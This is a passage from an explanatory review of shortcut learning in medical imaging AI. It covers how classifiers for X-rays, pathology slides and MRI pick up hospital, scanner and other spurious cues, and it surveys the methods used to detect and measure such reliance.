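Sourget's team also tested networks trained on complete films. For all five findings, the networks did better on films without lungs than on films with only lungs. With only the lungs visible, the AUC for atelectasis, effusion and pneumonia was near or below chance. As the researchers enlarged the mask over the lungs, pneumonia scores stayed above chance until the mask covered the entire film.

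The good AUCs on images without lungs show that these networks responded to something outside the lungs, but not how strongly. Suppose a network's output is the sum of a part from the lungs and a part from the border. Covering the lungs makes the lung part the same for every patient, so the border part alone determines how the patients are ranked. The AUC depends only on that ranking, so it is the same whether the border part is large or tiny.

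For example, suppose a score based on the lungs alone has an AUC of 0.92, one based on the border alone has an AUC of 0.86, and the two scores vary independently, with normal distributions of equal width. A network that weights the border score one-twentieth as heavily as the lung score has an AUC of 0.93 on complete films. Removing the border would lower its AUC by only about 0.01, but its AUC on films with the lungs removed would still be 0.86.

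The network's poor performance on films with only lungs is therefore the stronger sign that it relied on other regions, because a network that had learned to read lungs should have kept most of its accuracy. But lungs on a black background look unlike anything in the training data, and that alone could lower performance. The researchers compared the network's internal features for masked and complete films, using a measure on which 1 means the features point in the same direction. Similarity was 0.90 for films without lungs and 0.76 for films with only lungs, so comparing performance on the two may not be fair. Performance recovered when the researchers showed a wide margin around the lungs, but a margin both restores information and makes the film look more normal. Filling the covered area with realistic tissue, as Nauta and colleagues did with artificial skin, would help separate the two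 explanations.

The table gives the AUC for networks trained on each version of PadChest and tested on 22,004 complete NIH films.

| Training version | Atelectasis | Enlarged heart | Effusion | Pneumonia | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| No lungs | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| No lungs, boxed | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Only lungs | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
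| Only lungs, boxed | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

For every finding except pneumothorax, networks trained on the inside of the rectangle scored nearly as well as those trained on complete films, while networks trained on the outside scored not far above chance. So what the networks had learned from the edges of PadChest films mostly did not transfer. However, every network except the full-film ones was also tested on a kind of image it had not trained on, which could have lowered its score regardless of what it had learned.

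Networks trained on complete films probably used both the anatomy and the border. One of the researchers' heat maps for an enlarged heart highlighted a pacemaker, and another highlighted the heart itself.

### Knee X-rays and beer

Researchers can avoid the problems of masks by training a model to predict something that should not be visible anywhere in the image. Brandon Hill and colleagues at Dartmouth Health did this in 2024 with more than 25,000 knee X-rays from an osteoarthritis study, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. They trained ResNet18, a small standard network, to predict which patients avoided beer or refried beans. Medical Independent (2025) reports AUCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

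The team blamed cues such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers from the clinical sites. Dartmouth Health reports that a network could also predict the year an X-ray was taken, and that attempts to remove such cues had little success because the networks learned others.

Equipment may not explain everything. Men tend to have larger knees and to drink more beer. If 70% of the patients who avoided beer were women, compared with 40% of the rest, sex alone would give an AUC of 0.65 by the formula for ranking by hospital. Age and weight could add to that. Because these are physical traits of the patients, a network that used them might also predict beer drinking at other clinics, even if the knee showed no effect of beer.

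The study is most useful as a warning about claimed discoveries. An AUC of 0.7 for predicting a new disease from an X-ray is no better than a network's AUC for predicting who avoids beer. In *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, Murphy quotes the team's view that deep learning "was designed for prediction, not hypothesis testing".

### Estimating the score at another hospital

The shuffling method of Ong Ly and colleagues predicts a model's external score from two internal ones:

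predicted external AUC = internal AUC − shuffled AUC + 0.5.

Its predictions for chest X-rays from large public collections were mostly within 0.05 of the real scores. The other data were more varied.

| Data | Internal | Shuffled | Predicted | Actual external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| CT scans for interstitial lung disease | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
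| Heart tracings (ECG) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Breathing sounds | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Discharge notes | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Across all the datasets, internal scores were on average 0.20 too high and the predictions 0.04 too low. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the average for the predictions, but for most datasets the prediction still had a much smaller error than the internal score.

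The method also showed a problem with pooling data. Adding NIH films to MIMIC-CXR raised the shuffled AUC from 0.63 to 0.68, and the ordinary model's score on CheXpert fell from 0.73 to 0.69.

Heart tracings produced the largest error, plausibly because one of the two conditions was thickened heart muscle, which can produce larger voltages. Shuffling a tracing changes the order of the voltages but not their size, so a real sign of disease survives and the formula subtracts it as if it were a shortcut. The formula can also miss a shortcut that depends only on arrangement, such as a marker that moves from one corner to another, because shuffling the pixels removes it. Its effect then stays in the score, so the researchers say that their prediction is not a strict lower limit.

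For such cues they suggest applying the same formula with a different transformation, such as covering the lungs in a pneumonia study. The PadChest results allow a similar test for effusion. The networks trained on complete films had an internal AUC of at most 0.93, and those trained without lungs had at least 0.85, so the formula predicts an external AUC of no more than 0.58. The networks trained on complete films scored 0.72 on the NIH films. The formula assumes that these networks relied fully on cues outside the lungs and that none of those cues would help at another hospital. For effusion, at least one of those assumptions must be wrong.

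## Predicting the hospital or scanner from the image

Masking works only for cues confined to part of the image. Detector noise, processing, tissue stain and file compression affect every pixel, usually in ways a person cannot see. Researchers look for such cues by training a classifier to predict the hospital or scanner instead of the disease, as Zech and colleagues did with chest X-rays and Badgeley and colleagues with hip X-rays. Some train a whole network on the images to learn what information the images contain. Others freeze an already trained network and fit a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to its internal features to learn what information the network has kept.

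These classifiers have an easy task because every image comes with a correct hospital label, whereas disease labels are often wrong. The signal also repeats across the whole image, while a faint pneumonia may affect only a small part of one lung. Suppose one scanner's noise is 2% stronger than another's, which is far too little to see. A 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels, and if they were all independent, an estimate of the noise level would have a standard error of about 0.3%. The difference between the scanners would then be more than six standard errors, enough to tell them apart from a single image. The real margin is smaller because neighbouring pixels are not independent and the network has to separate noise from anatomy.

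### Hospital signatures on pathology slides

To make a pathology slide, a laboratory freezes the tissue or preserves it in formalin and wax, cuts a thin section, stains it blue and pink with haematoxylin and eosin, and scans it. Each step varies between laboratories. The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) is an archive of more than 20,000 slide images from 24 types of tumour, made with tissue from many hospitals. Developers have often trained and tested models on TCGA alone.

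Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, trained networks to predict which hospital had submitted a TCGA slide. The average AUC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998 across six cancers. A network given the patients' clinical characteristics instead of the slides averaged only 0.623, so recorded differences between the hospitals' patients explain little of the accuracy achieved from slides. Standard methods for evening out stain colours reduced the AUC, but it stayed above 0.850 with every method and cancer.

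The hospital was also useful for prediction, because in breast cancer, hormone-receptor status, genetic ancestry and progression-free survival all varied significantly between hospitals. To measure how much this inflated accuracy, the researchers compared two ways of splitting the slides into three parts, training on two and testing on the third each time. The standard split ignored the hospital. The other, which they call preserved-site cross-validation, kept all of a hospital's slides in the same part, so no model was tested on slides from a hospital in its training data.

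Keeping all of a hospital's patients in the same part of the data can leave one part with far more positive cases than another. Howard and colleagues therefore used quadratic programming, an optimisation method, to assign hospitals so that the parts were as balanced as possible. The method balanced them perfectly for 32 of 58 features. It could not help much when one hospital dominated, as with a genetic marker in bowel cancer, where one part contained over three quarters of the patients.

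| Feature predicted | Cancer | AUC, hospitals mixed | AUC, hospitals kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry | Bowel | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| Three-year survival without progression | Lung, squamous | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| *RHOA* mutation | Head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| *ALK* gene fusion | Lung, adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |
| Mucinous tumour type | Bowel | 0.788 | 0.712 |

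Keeping hospitals apart lowered the AUC by an average of 0.069 across the 58 features. Of the 56 that the models could predict with hospitals mixed, 51 scored lower and 20 were no longer detectable. Some of the rarer mutations had so few positive cases that chance may explain part of their fall, including the AUCs well below 0.5.

A lower score on an external test could also mean that unfamiliar staining made real signs harder to read. Scores for features that pathologists can see, such as tumour grade and whether a breast cancer is lobular or ductal, fell little or not at all, while the score for ancestry in breast cancer fell to chance. This suggests that staining is not the full explanation, though a change of stain may affect visible features less than faint ones. Howard and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can remove a true biological association if it exists at only one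 hospital.

Researchers looked for more direct evidence of a hospital shortcut in slides from the University of Chicago, the only hospital in the breast cancer data where most patients had African ancestry. A model that predicted ancestry by recognising the hospital should wrongly assign African ancestry to Chicago's European patients. Models whose training data included Chicago slides made this error significantly more often than models that had never seen one. This is consistent with a hospital shortcut, but the test covered only 20 patients, three of them European. The researchers counted 2,206 small image tiles, which makes the sample look larger than it is.

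### Medical centres in pathology foundation models

Many developers now start from a pathology foundation model, already trained on many slides without disease labels. The model turns each patch of tissue into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the developer trains a small classifier on the embeddings. If the embeddings contain information about the hospital as well as the tissue, every classifier built on the model could learn to use the hospital as a shortcut.

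de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten public models on 2,000 TCGA patches from five cancer types and five medical centres. A linear probe on the embeddings of Phikon-v2, one of the ten, identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83.0%. The comparison is a little unfair to biology, because some patches may not contain enough tissue detail to identify the cancer, whereas every patch contains the stain.

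The researchers also introduced a robustness index, which examines each patch's *k* nearest neighbours, meaning the patches with the most similar embeddings. With *k* = 50, it divides the number of neighbours that share the patch's cancer type by the number that share its centre:

*R* = (neighbours of the same type) / (neighbours from the same centre).

A value above 1 means that cancer type affects which patches are close together more than the centre does. Only Virchow2 exceeded 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than its predecessor Phikon at 0.84, so a newer model is not always more robust.

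This ratio has a weakness. A neighbour that shares both the type and the centre counts on both the top and the bottom, which pulls the ratio towards 1 without showing which of the two matters. PathoROB, a later benchmark from a larger team that included all three of the same researchers, removes such neighbours from the calculation. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) gives its formula as

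RI = SO / (SO + OS),

where SO counts neighbours of the same biological class from another centre, and OS counts neighbours of another class from the same centre. It also leaves out neighbours from the same physical unit, such as a slide. The result runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose that 20 of a patch's 50 neighbours share its type and centre, 10 share only its type, 15 share only its centre and 5 share neither. The original ratio is (20 + 10)/(20 + 15), or 0.86, which looks close to balance. The PathoROB index is 10/(10 + 15), or 0.40. A ratio of 1 corresponds to an index of 0.5, so scores on the two scales are not directly comparable.

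Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, used PathoROB to test 20 models on 28 biological classes from 34 centres, and found that none was fully robust. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that scores in the earlier preprint ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. At the lowest score, neighbours from the same centre slightly outnumber neighbours of the same class, while at the highest, same-class neighbours outnumber same-centre ones by about seven to one. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) cites studies in which features encoded the centre and scanner more prominently than the biology. The PathoROB scores suggest that this is no longer true of the best models.

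Even good models keep information about which hospital an image came from. According to HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI*, the hospital could be identified from the models' features with 88% to 98% accuracy. Models trained on larger and more varied data were more robust, as were those trained on text reports as well as images. The correlation between the amount of training data and robustness was 0.692, but larger models also differ from smaller ones in other ways, so more data may not be the whole reason.

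#### Whether the centre causes errors

de Jong and colleagues went beyond probing by examining mistakes. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each patch the most common cancer type among its neighbours. When it was wrong, they checked where the misleading neighbours came from. For the two cancers with slides from all five centres, a fifth of those neighbours should have shared the patch's centre if the centre had no influence. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

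The centre influenced these predictions, but a nearest-neighbour classifier compares whole embeddings and cannot ignore any part of them. A trained classifier can learn to give no weight to the numbers that describe the centre if its training data favour doing so. HealthCapital describes a classifier whose training data instead led it to associate one hospital with healthy tissue. It confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch from that hospital as normal.

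Other recent tests are more encouraging. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours in controlled staining and scanning experiments. Three foundation models performed well, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. In *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts*, most models had near-perfect scores for detecting bowel tumours, whether or not the test slides came from a source they had trained on. According to the benchmark, results may differ for other organs and for tasks such as predicting survival. That fits the TCGA results, where models remained accurate at predicting visible features but not survival.

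### Predicting the site with an untrained network

A successful probe does not necessarily show what a model learned in pretraining. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (Rahbar, August 2026) tested this on brain MRI, using scans of 546 people from six sites in ABIDE-I, a collection made for autism research. The study repeated the main tests at six other sites from its successor, ABIDE-II. Rahbar probed a network pretrained on about 41,000 brain scans, another pretrained on CT scans, and an untrained copy of the same design with random weights.

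The scores below are accuracies adjusted so that 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score is (accuracy − 1/*K*) / (1 − 1/*K*), where *K* is the number of sites and accuracy is averaged over the sites. For six sites, a score of 0.95 means the probe was right about 96% of the time.

| Input to the probe | Site, ABIDE-I | Site, ABIDE-II | Best clinical or demographic score, ABIDE-I |
|---|---|---|---|
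| Brain-pretrained network, last layer | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| CT-pretrained network, last layer | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Untrained network, last layer | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| Scan shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 points, no network | 0.95 | not reported | 0.33 |

The untrained network revealed the site as well as the pretrained ones did. The raw scan did too after Rahbar shrank it to 1,728 values, too few to show much anatomy. The site information was therefore already in the scans rather than created by pretraining, and all the networks preserved it.

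Rahbar argues that developers have to remove scanner information deliberately, from the scans or from the network's output, rather than try to fix the pretraining. Rahbar also recommends that every probing study report results for an untrained network and for the raw input. Without those controls, the 0.95 for the brain-pretrained network could be mistaken for evidence that pretraining teaches models to recognise scanners. The 99.3% for Phikon-v2 likewise shows that its embeddings contain information about the centre, but not how much of that information pretraining added. The controls do not undermine the findings of Zech and Howard, which were about what the images contain. Comparisons between pathology models also remain useful, since models can inherit the same hospital signature but give it different weight.

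A rougher version of the same control in pathology gave a different result. *Biased data, biased AI* used features from two networks of identical structure to predict which of more than 140 institutions had supplied a TCGA slide. Features from a network trained only on non-medical pictures gave 70% accuracy, and those from one trained to classify cancers on TCGA slides gave more than 86%. Most of the information was available without training on medical images, but training on TCGA slides seems to have added some. That is plausible because hospitals contributed different mixes of cancers, so recognising the hospital would have helped the network classify them.

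Rahbar's comparison includes only two pretrained networks, both of the same design. The scans had little preparation, with the skull left in and no alignment to a standard brain, so some of the signal may have come from how each site framed the head. The usual preparation might remove part of that signal.

Sites differ in the people they recruit as well as in their equipment. Removing the effects of age, sex and diagnosis left at least 95% of the site score, but unrecorded differences between people, such as head movement, could still contribute to it. Scanning the same people at several sites would separate the effects of equipment from those of recruitment. Rahbar cites an earlier study by Yamashita and colleagues that did this and found both effects comparable in size to those of the psychiatric disorders under study.

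### Recorded race in radiographs

In the best-known prediction of this kind, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that networks could recognise patients' self-reported race from X-rays and CT scans, which radiologists do not expect to be possible. Rahbar recounts that the confounders they measured did not explain this result, and that the networks still succeeded on heavily degraded images.

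Differences in how images are acquired are one possible explanation for models' ability to recognise race. If patients of different races tend to go to different hospitals, or have bedside x-rays at different rates, the machine and its settings will predict race. This remains possible even though models can still recognise race in degraded images, because the site of a brain scan could also be predicted after the scan was shrunk to 1,728 values. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found in two public collections that the settings for acquiring and processing images influenced the predictions of models trained to recognise race. This supports acquisition as a partial explanation, since settings can shift a model's predictions even if the model also uses information from the body. Lotter thought that many factors probably contribute.

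In pathology, too, the hospital's signature could account for nearly all of the ancestry signal in one set of images and much less of it in another. When Howard and colleagues trained and tested models on images from different hospitals, prediction of ancestry fell to chance in breast and squamous lung cancer but still had an AUC of 0.795 in bowel cancer.

### From encoded to used

A cue is encoded if it can be read from a model's internal features, and used if changing it changes the model's output. Suppose a network reduces each X-ray to two numbers, one for cloudiness in the lungs and one for the scanner, and calculates its pneumonia score as 2 × cloudiness + 0 × scanner. A probe would identify the scanner perfectly, but the scanner would have no effect on the score. The main dispute about nuisance-prediction tests is whether they reveal anything about use. A high score on these tests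 shows that a shortcut is available, but not which models use it. The studies above suggest that hospital and scanner cues are available almost everywhere.

#### Field strength in breast MRI

One way to find out whether a model relies on a cue is to make the cue predict the label in training but not in the test. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) did this with MRI scans of more than 900 breast cancer patients from a single institution. The networks had to distinguish slices with a tumour from slices without one. The researchers examined more than 100 recorded features of patients, treatment and equipment. For each feature they tested, they chose the training and validation images so that all the tumour slices came from patients with one value of the feature and all the tumour-free slices came from patients with another. The test patients were a random sample, in whom the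 feature did not predict the label.

| Feature linked to the label | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (400 training patients) | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Type of surgery | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Menopause | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Ethnicity | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Magnetic field strength | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Vertical orientation | 1.00 | 0.52 |

These figures are for ResNet-50, a standard network, and a second design behaved similarly. When field strength was the cue, the networks labelled images from 1.5-tesla scanners as tumours and images from 3-tesla scanners as tumour-free. A test patient's slices all come from the same scanner, whether or not they show the tumour, so this rule is right about half the time. The researchers repeated the experiment ten times with different patients and found the same large drop in accuracy. They could not tell the two kinds of image apart by eye.

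Ethnicity and menopause also predicted the training labels perfectly, yet accuracy on the test patients stayed above 0.7. Those networks must have learned something about tumours, presumably because ethnicity and menopausal status were harder to read from a slice than field strength. Networks therefore seem more likely to use a cue they can read easily, so a near-perfect probe score is a reasonable warning sign.

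The experiment tests networks under the worst possible link, so it doesn't show how breast MRI models behave in practice. In the original data, slices with and without tumours come from the same patients and scanners, so field strength would be of little use in telling them apart. Orientation is even more artificial, because it reflects whether the researchers flipped an image during data augmentation (the routine alteration of training images to add variety) rather than a scanner setting.

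#### Comparing the weights of two classifiers

*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) tries to measure use without building new datasets or editing images. The last step of most classifiers is a weighted sum of the internal features, so the weights for a diagnosis show which features raise its score. The method freezes the network, trains a second set of weights to predict the scanner from the same features, and compares the two sets. After reducing both to the directions in which the features vary most, it calculates their cosine similarity:

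cos(*w*, *v*) = (*w* · *v*) / (‖*w*‖ ‖*v*‖),

where *w* is the set of weights for the diagnosis and *v* the set for the scanner. A value near 1 or −1 means that the two classifiers rely on the same features, and a value near 0 is meant to show that the diagnosis ignores the scanner.

The study applied this to a network that identifies which part of a fetus an ultrasound image shows: head, abdomen, femur or thorax. A probe could identify the scanner from the network's features with an AUC of 0.914, but the weights for the scanner and the body part had a similarity close to 0, so the network apparently did not use the scanner information. Knowing the scanner would also have barely helped with this task, because each scanner had supplied many images of every body part.

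The researchers then selected images so that about 70% of those showing each body part came from one scanner. The similarity rose, and rose further in a network trained to predict the scanner and the body part together. They took this as proof that the method detects shortcuts. But in those data the body part also predicts the scanner, so the weights used to predict the scanner could have shifted towards anatomy while the network still identified body parts properly. The researchers concede that the method cannot determine which way the dependence runs. Testing the network on images that break the pattern, as Won and colleagues did, would determine this.

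The method's main result concerns SA-SonoNet, a network that predicts premature birth from ultrasound images of the cervix.

| Variable | Probe AUC | Similarity to the weights for premature birth |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the cervix | 0.80 | moderate |
| Pixel spacing | 0.95 | moderate |
| Scanner | 0.77 | weak |
| Birth weight | 0.61 | strong |

The paper concludes that the network relies on clinically meaningful information, such as the length of the cervix, and not on the scanner. It dismisses the strong result for birth weight because the probe could barely predict birth weight. Pixel spacing, the real distance that one pixel covers, is harder to dismiss. It depends on how staff set up the image. The network's developers had a good reason to supply it as an input, which was to let the network judge size, but the network could also use it as a clue to the hospital or the machine. The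 similarity score cannot separate these two uses.

A low similarity doesn't prove that a cue is unused either, because the formula treats every feature direction as equally important, however much it varies between patients. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 9 and 1, the diagnosis adds them together, and the scanner classifier subtracts the second from the first. The cosine similarity of the weights is 0, but the two scores have a correlation of 0.8 across patients because both depend mostly on the first feature. Rahbar found a similar overlap in a network that outlines brain structures on MRI. Removing the directions that predicted the site from every layer cut the network's agreement with the reference outlines from 0.84 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.83. The features that identified the site also described the anatomy,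 so the information the network needed was not cleanly separate from the information it should have ignored.

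## Heat maps, edited images and internal features

Developers often want to know which part of an image produced a high score from a trained model. They usually use heat maps, partly because these need no extra labels.

### How software makes a heat map

A gradient heat map shows how much the model's score would change if a single pixel became slightly brighter. For a score *S* and a pixel *x*, the value on the map is ∂*S*/∂*x*. Software computes this with the same backward calculation used to train the network, but applies it to the pixels instead of the network's weights. If the model relies on a marker in the corner, the marker's pixels should have large values.

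Gradients can also be near zero for a marker that affects the score, because they measure only the effect of tiny changes. Suppose the score is twice the marker's brightness, up to a maximum of 1. At full brightness, a slight change has no effect, so the gradient is zero, even though deleting the marker would lower the score from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients fades the image in from a blank one and adds up the gradients along the way, so it would credit this marker with the full 1. The COVID-19 audit used a method of this kind.

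Occlusion methods instead hide one part of the image at a time and record the change in the score. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, do this for networks that divide an image into 196 patches. The influence of patch *k* is

Δ<sub>*k*</sub> = *ŷ* − *ŷ*<sub>−*k*</sub>,

where *ŷ* is the model's probability for the correct class and *ŷ*<sub>−*k*</sub> is the probability without that patch.

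Hiding one patch at a time can miss cues when any one of them is enough to produce the prediction. Suppose a film has both an "R" and the word PORTABLE, and the model gives a probability of 0.9 if either is visible and 0.1 if neither is. Hiding either one alone changes nothing, so both have an influence of zero. SHAP, a method based on Shapley values from game theory, averages each part's effect over every order in which the parts could be added. The "R" raises the probability by 0.8 if it is added first and by nothing if it is added second, so its value is 0.4. PORTABLE has the same value for the same reason. With 196 patches there are far too many orders to try, so software approximates the average.

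A model may also respond to the grey or black shape that hides a patch. Kang and colleagues avoid this by dropping the patch, which transformers allow. They then divide the influence of the patches outside the object's bounding box by the influence of those inside it. Suppose a marker's patch changes the predicted probability by 0.3 and the other 149 patches outside the lungs have no effect. The 46 patches over the lungs change the probability by 0.05 on average and 0.1 at most. The ratio of the averages is only 0.04, but the ratio of the largest values is 3, which exposes the marker. Someone has to outline the lungs, but they don't need to suspect the marker beforehand. Kang and colleagues tested the method mainly on everyday photographs, with a case study on breast masses.

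In *Advancing human-centric AI for robust X-ray analysis through holistic self-supervised learning* (2024), the RayDINO model correctly reported a fracture on one X-ray, but its heat map highlighted a rigid neck brace instead of the broken collarbone, which was only partly in the picture. The paper suggests that the model had learned to associate braces with fractures. That is plausible, but erasing the brace and running the model again would be a better test than the map.

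### Planting a cue and checking the map

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) asked in *Right for the Wrong Reason* whether interpretable methods can detect shortcuts that performance measures miss when the training and test data are similar. To answer this, researchers need a model whose shortcut they already know.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models to rely on a cue by adding it to one class of training images. In X-rays of children's hands, for example, they put the hospital tag "MGH" on every film from before puberty. They also used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and their other cues were a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on a cue if adding it to images the model had put in other classes switched more than 85% of them to the cue's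 class. For comparison, they trained models in which fewer than 10% switched.

They then measured how closely each heat map resembled an ideal one that highlights only the tag. They counted scores of 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate resemblance and scores above 0.75 as high. All the images in this test contained the tag.

| Method | Hand, model uses tag | Hand, model ignores tag | Knee, model uses tag | Knee, model ignores tag |
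|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| SmoothGrad (averages over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Guided backpropagation (drops negative signals) | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model used it, but they also tended to highlight it when the model did not. SmoothGrad's maps of knee images showed almost no difference between the two cases. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it. These scores measure how alike two pictures are, so they don't give the share of shortcuts that a method would catch.

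A developer who doesn't suspect a tag may also look only at images without one, where the map has nothing to highlight. On such X-rays, the maps of models that used the tag and models that ignored it had a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.39 for three of the four methods. The maps differed, but a developer with a single model has nothing to compare them with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply to this work with partly compatible results, found that explanations often contain substantial information about a model's reliance on a planted cue, but in forms that people often can't perceive.

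Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. For classifiers that relied on a planted cue, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with a heat map. Warning people about possible cues didn't change either figure. The median fell to 2 only among people who had both a warning and an explanation from TCAV, a method that tests whether a concept chosen by the user affects the score. The user must already suspect the concept, because TCAV requires examples of it. Radiologists might do better with X-rays than these participants did with dogs.

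### Cues without a location

None of the heat-map methods reliably revealed the blurred background, and TCAV also performed poorly on it, even though the researchers knew it was there. A heat map shows where a model is sensitive but not which property of the pixels matters. Scanner noise is even harder to detect because each pixel supplies only a tiny part of the evidence, so the map has no clear peak. If a model instead relies on a cue inside the organ, such as a chest drain that crosses the lung, its map will highlight the organ, and a radiologist may conclude that the model is working properly.

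Achara and colleagues tried to overcome this by comparing maps statistically across a whole dataset. Their method, OSCAR, needs three networks: the one under audit (*A*), one trained for the same diagnosis on balanced data (*B*), and one trained to recognise the suspected cue (*C*). It divides each heat map into regions, ranks them by importance, and takes each region's median rank over all the test images. It then measures how well the rankings of *A* and *C* agree after allowing for their agreement with *B*, using a partial correlation:

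*r*<sub>AC·B</sub> = (*r*<sub>AC</sub> − *r*<sub>AB</sub>*r*<sub>BC</sub>) / √[(1 − *r*<sub>AB</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>BC</sub>²)].

If *A* and *C* have a correlation of 0.8, *A* and *B* of 0.5, and *B* and *C* of 0.4, the partial correlation between *A* and *C* controlling for *B* is 0.76. Most of the agreement between *A* and *C* remains, which suggests that the audited network relies on the cue.

The researchers tested sex as the cue rather than a hospital or scanner. They trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs on 10,000 CheXpert films, in which all but 25 films of women showed fluid and all but 25 films of men showed none. The partial correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for ResNet-50 and 0.76 to 0.80 for InceptionV3. It fell towards zero as the researchers raised the share of films that broke this pattern to 40%. In a similar test on photographs of faces, the correlation became negative.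 The researchers think this difference arises because the cue is local in faces and diffuse in X-rays, but say they can't be certain.

They also weakened the network's response to the regions that OSCAR had linked to the cue. For ResNet-50, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 21% to 75% on faces but only from 26% to 30% on X-rays. For InceptionV3, this accuracy fell from 35% to 33% on X-rays. The X-ray results may be poor because the cue is diffuse, leaving no single region to suppress, or because the wrong regions were chosen.

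OSCAR can show that two networks rely on the same regions, but not that they use the same features there. It also depends on the quality of the heat maps. Its P values are probably too low, because a ResNet-50 map of this kind has only 49 independent positions, but the researchers stretched it over at least 196 grid squares and then shuffled the squares as if each were independent.

### Adding a disease to a real X-ray

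Editing an image tests more directly whether a model uses a feature. The skin studies did this with ink and scale bars, which are easy to add, but adding a convincing pneumonia requires an image generator. Cooke and colleagues built RoentMod from RoentGen, which generates chest X-rays from written descriptions. RoentMod adds noise to a compressed version of a real X-ray, then removes the noise, guided by a prompt that names the finding to add.

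A radiologist and a radiology resident each assessed 400 edited films without seeing the prompts. They judged 745 of the 800 realistic. Six findings appeared as requested in 89% (pneumonia) to 99% (hernia and lung mass) of cases. Emphysema appeared in only 76% and small nodules in only 70%, so the researchers dropped both.

They then added one finding at a time to normal MIMIC-CXR films and measured how many percentile points each model's score for each of the six findings rose within its usual range. A model that recognised each disease by its own signs would raise only the score for the added disease. All four published models raised other scores too.

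| Model | Response to findings that RoentMod had added |
|---|---|
| ElixrB | Strong for every finding, with rises of 58–75 points when predicting pneumonia or oedema |
| TorchXRayVision, several collections | Strong rises in every score after a mass, effusion, enlarged heart or oedema |
| TorchXRayVision, NIH only | Weaker signs of shortcuts |
| Ark+ | Weakest overall, but a lung mass raised every score by 20–58 points |

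The shortcut in these tests is another disease, not a marker or scanner. The models seem to have learned, in part, that sick patients tend to have several diseases at once, so a sign of one raises the scores for the others.

#### Whether the edit changes anything else

This conclusion depends on RoentMod adding only the requested disease, but it often added more. The readers saw an enlarged heart in 92% of films with added oedema, which is medically reasonable because heart failure causes both. They also saw an enlarged heart in 35–50% of films with each of the other added findings. A model that raised its score for an enlarged heart on those films would often be right.

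That can't explain all the results. The researchers reported median changes, and a correct model's median change should be small when fewer than half of the films show an enlarged heart. Hernia scores also rose after the researchers added oedema, which has no obvious connection to hernia.

However, the generator may leave other traces. Both foundation models, ElixrB and Ark+, tended to report oedema on edited films whatever disease RoentMod had added. They could be using other diseases as a cue for oedema, but a faint haze from the editing would have the same effect. Passing a normal film through the generator without adding any disease would help to distinguish these explanations. Measures of how well RoentMod preserved the rest of the film disagreed. When compared using one network's features, the edited films were closer to the originals than real follow-up films of the same patients were,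 but using another network's features, they were further away.

#### Retraining on edited films

Cooke and colleagues trained a new model on NIH films and edited copies of them. The table compares its AUC with that of the TorchXRayVision model trained on NIH films alone.

| Finding | NIH | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 → 0.950 | 0.756 → 0.809 | 0.734 → 0.798 | 0.890 → 0.907 |
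| Oedema | 0.766 → 0.901 | 0.682 → 0.760 | 0.702 → 0.762 | 0.762 → 0.796 |
| Effusion | 0.862 → 0.909 | 0.813 → 0.881 | 0.822 → 0.851 | 0.832 → 0.847 |
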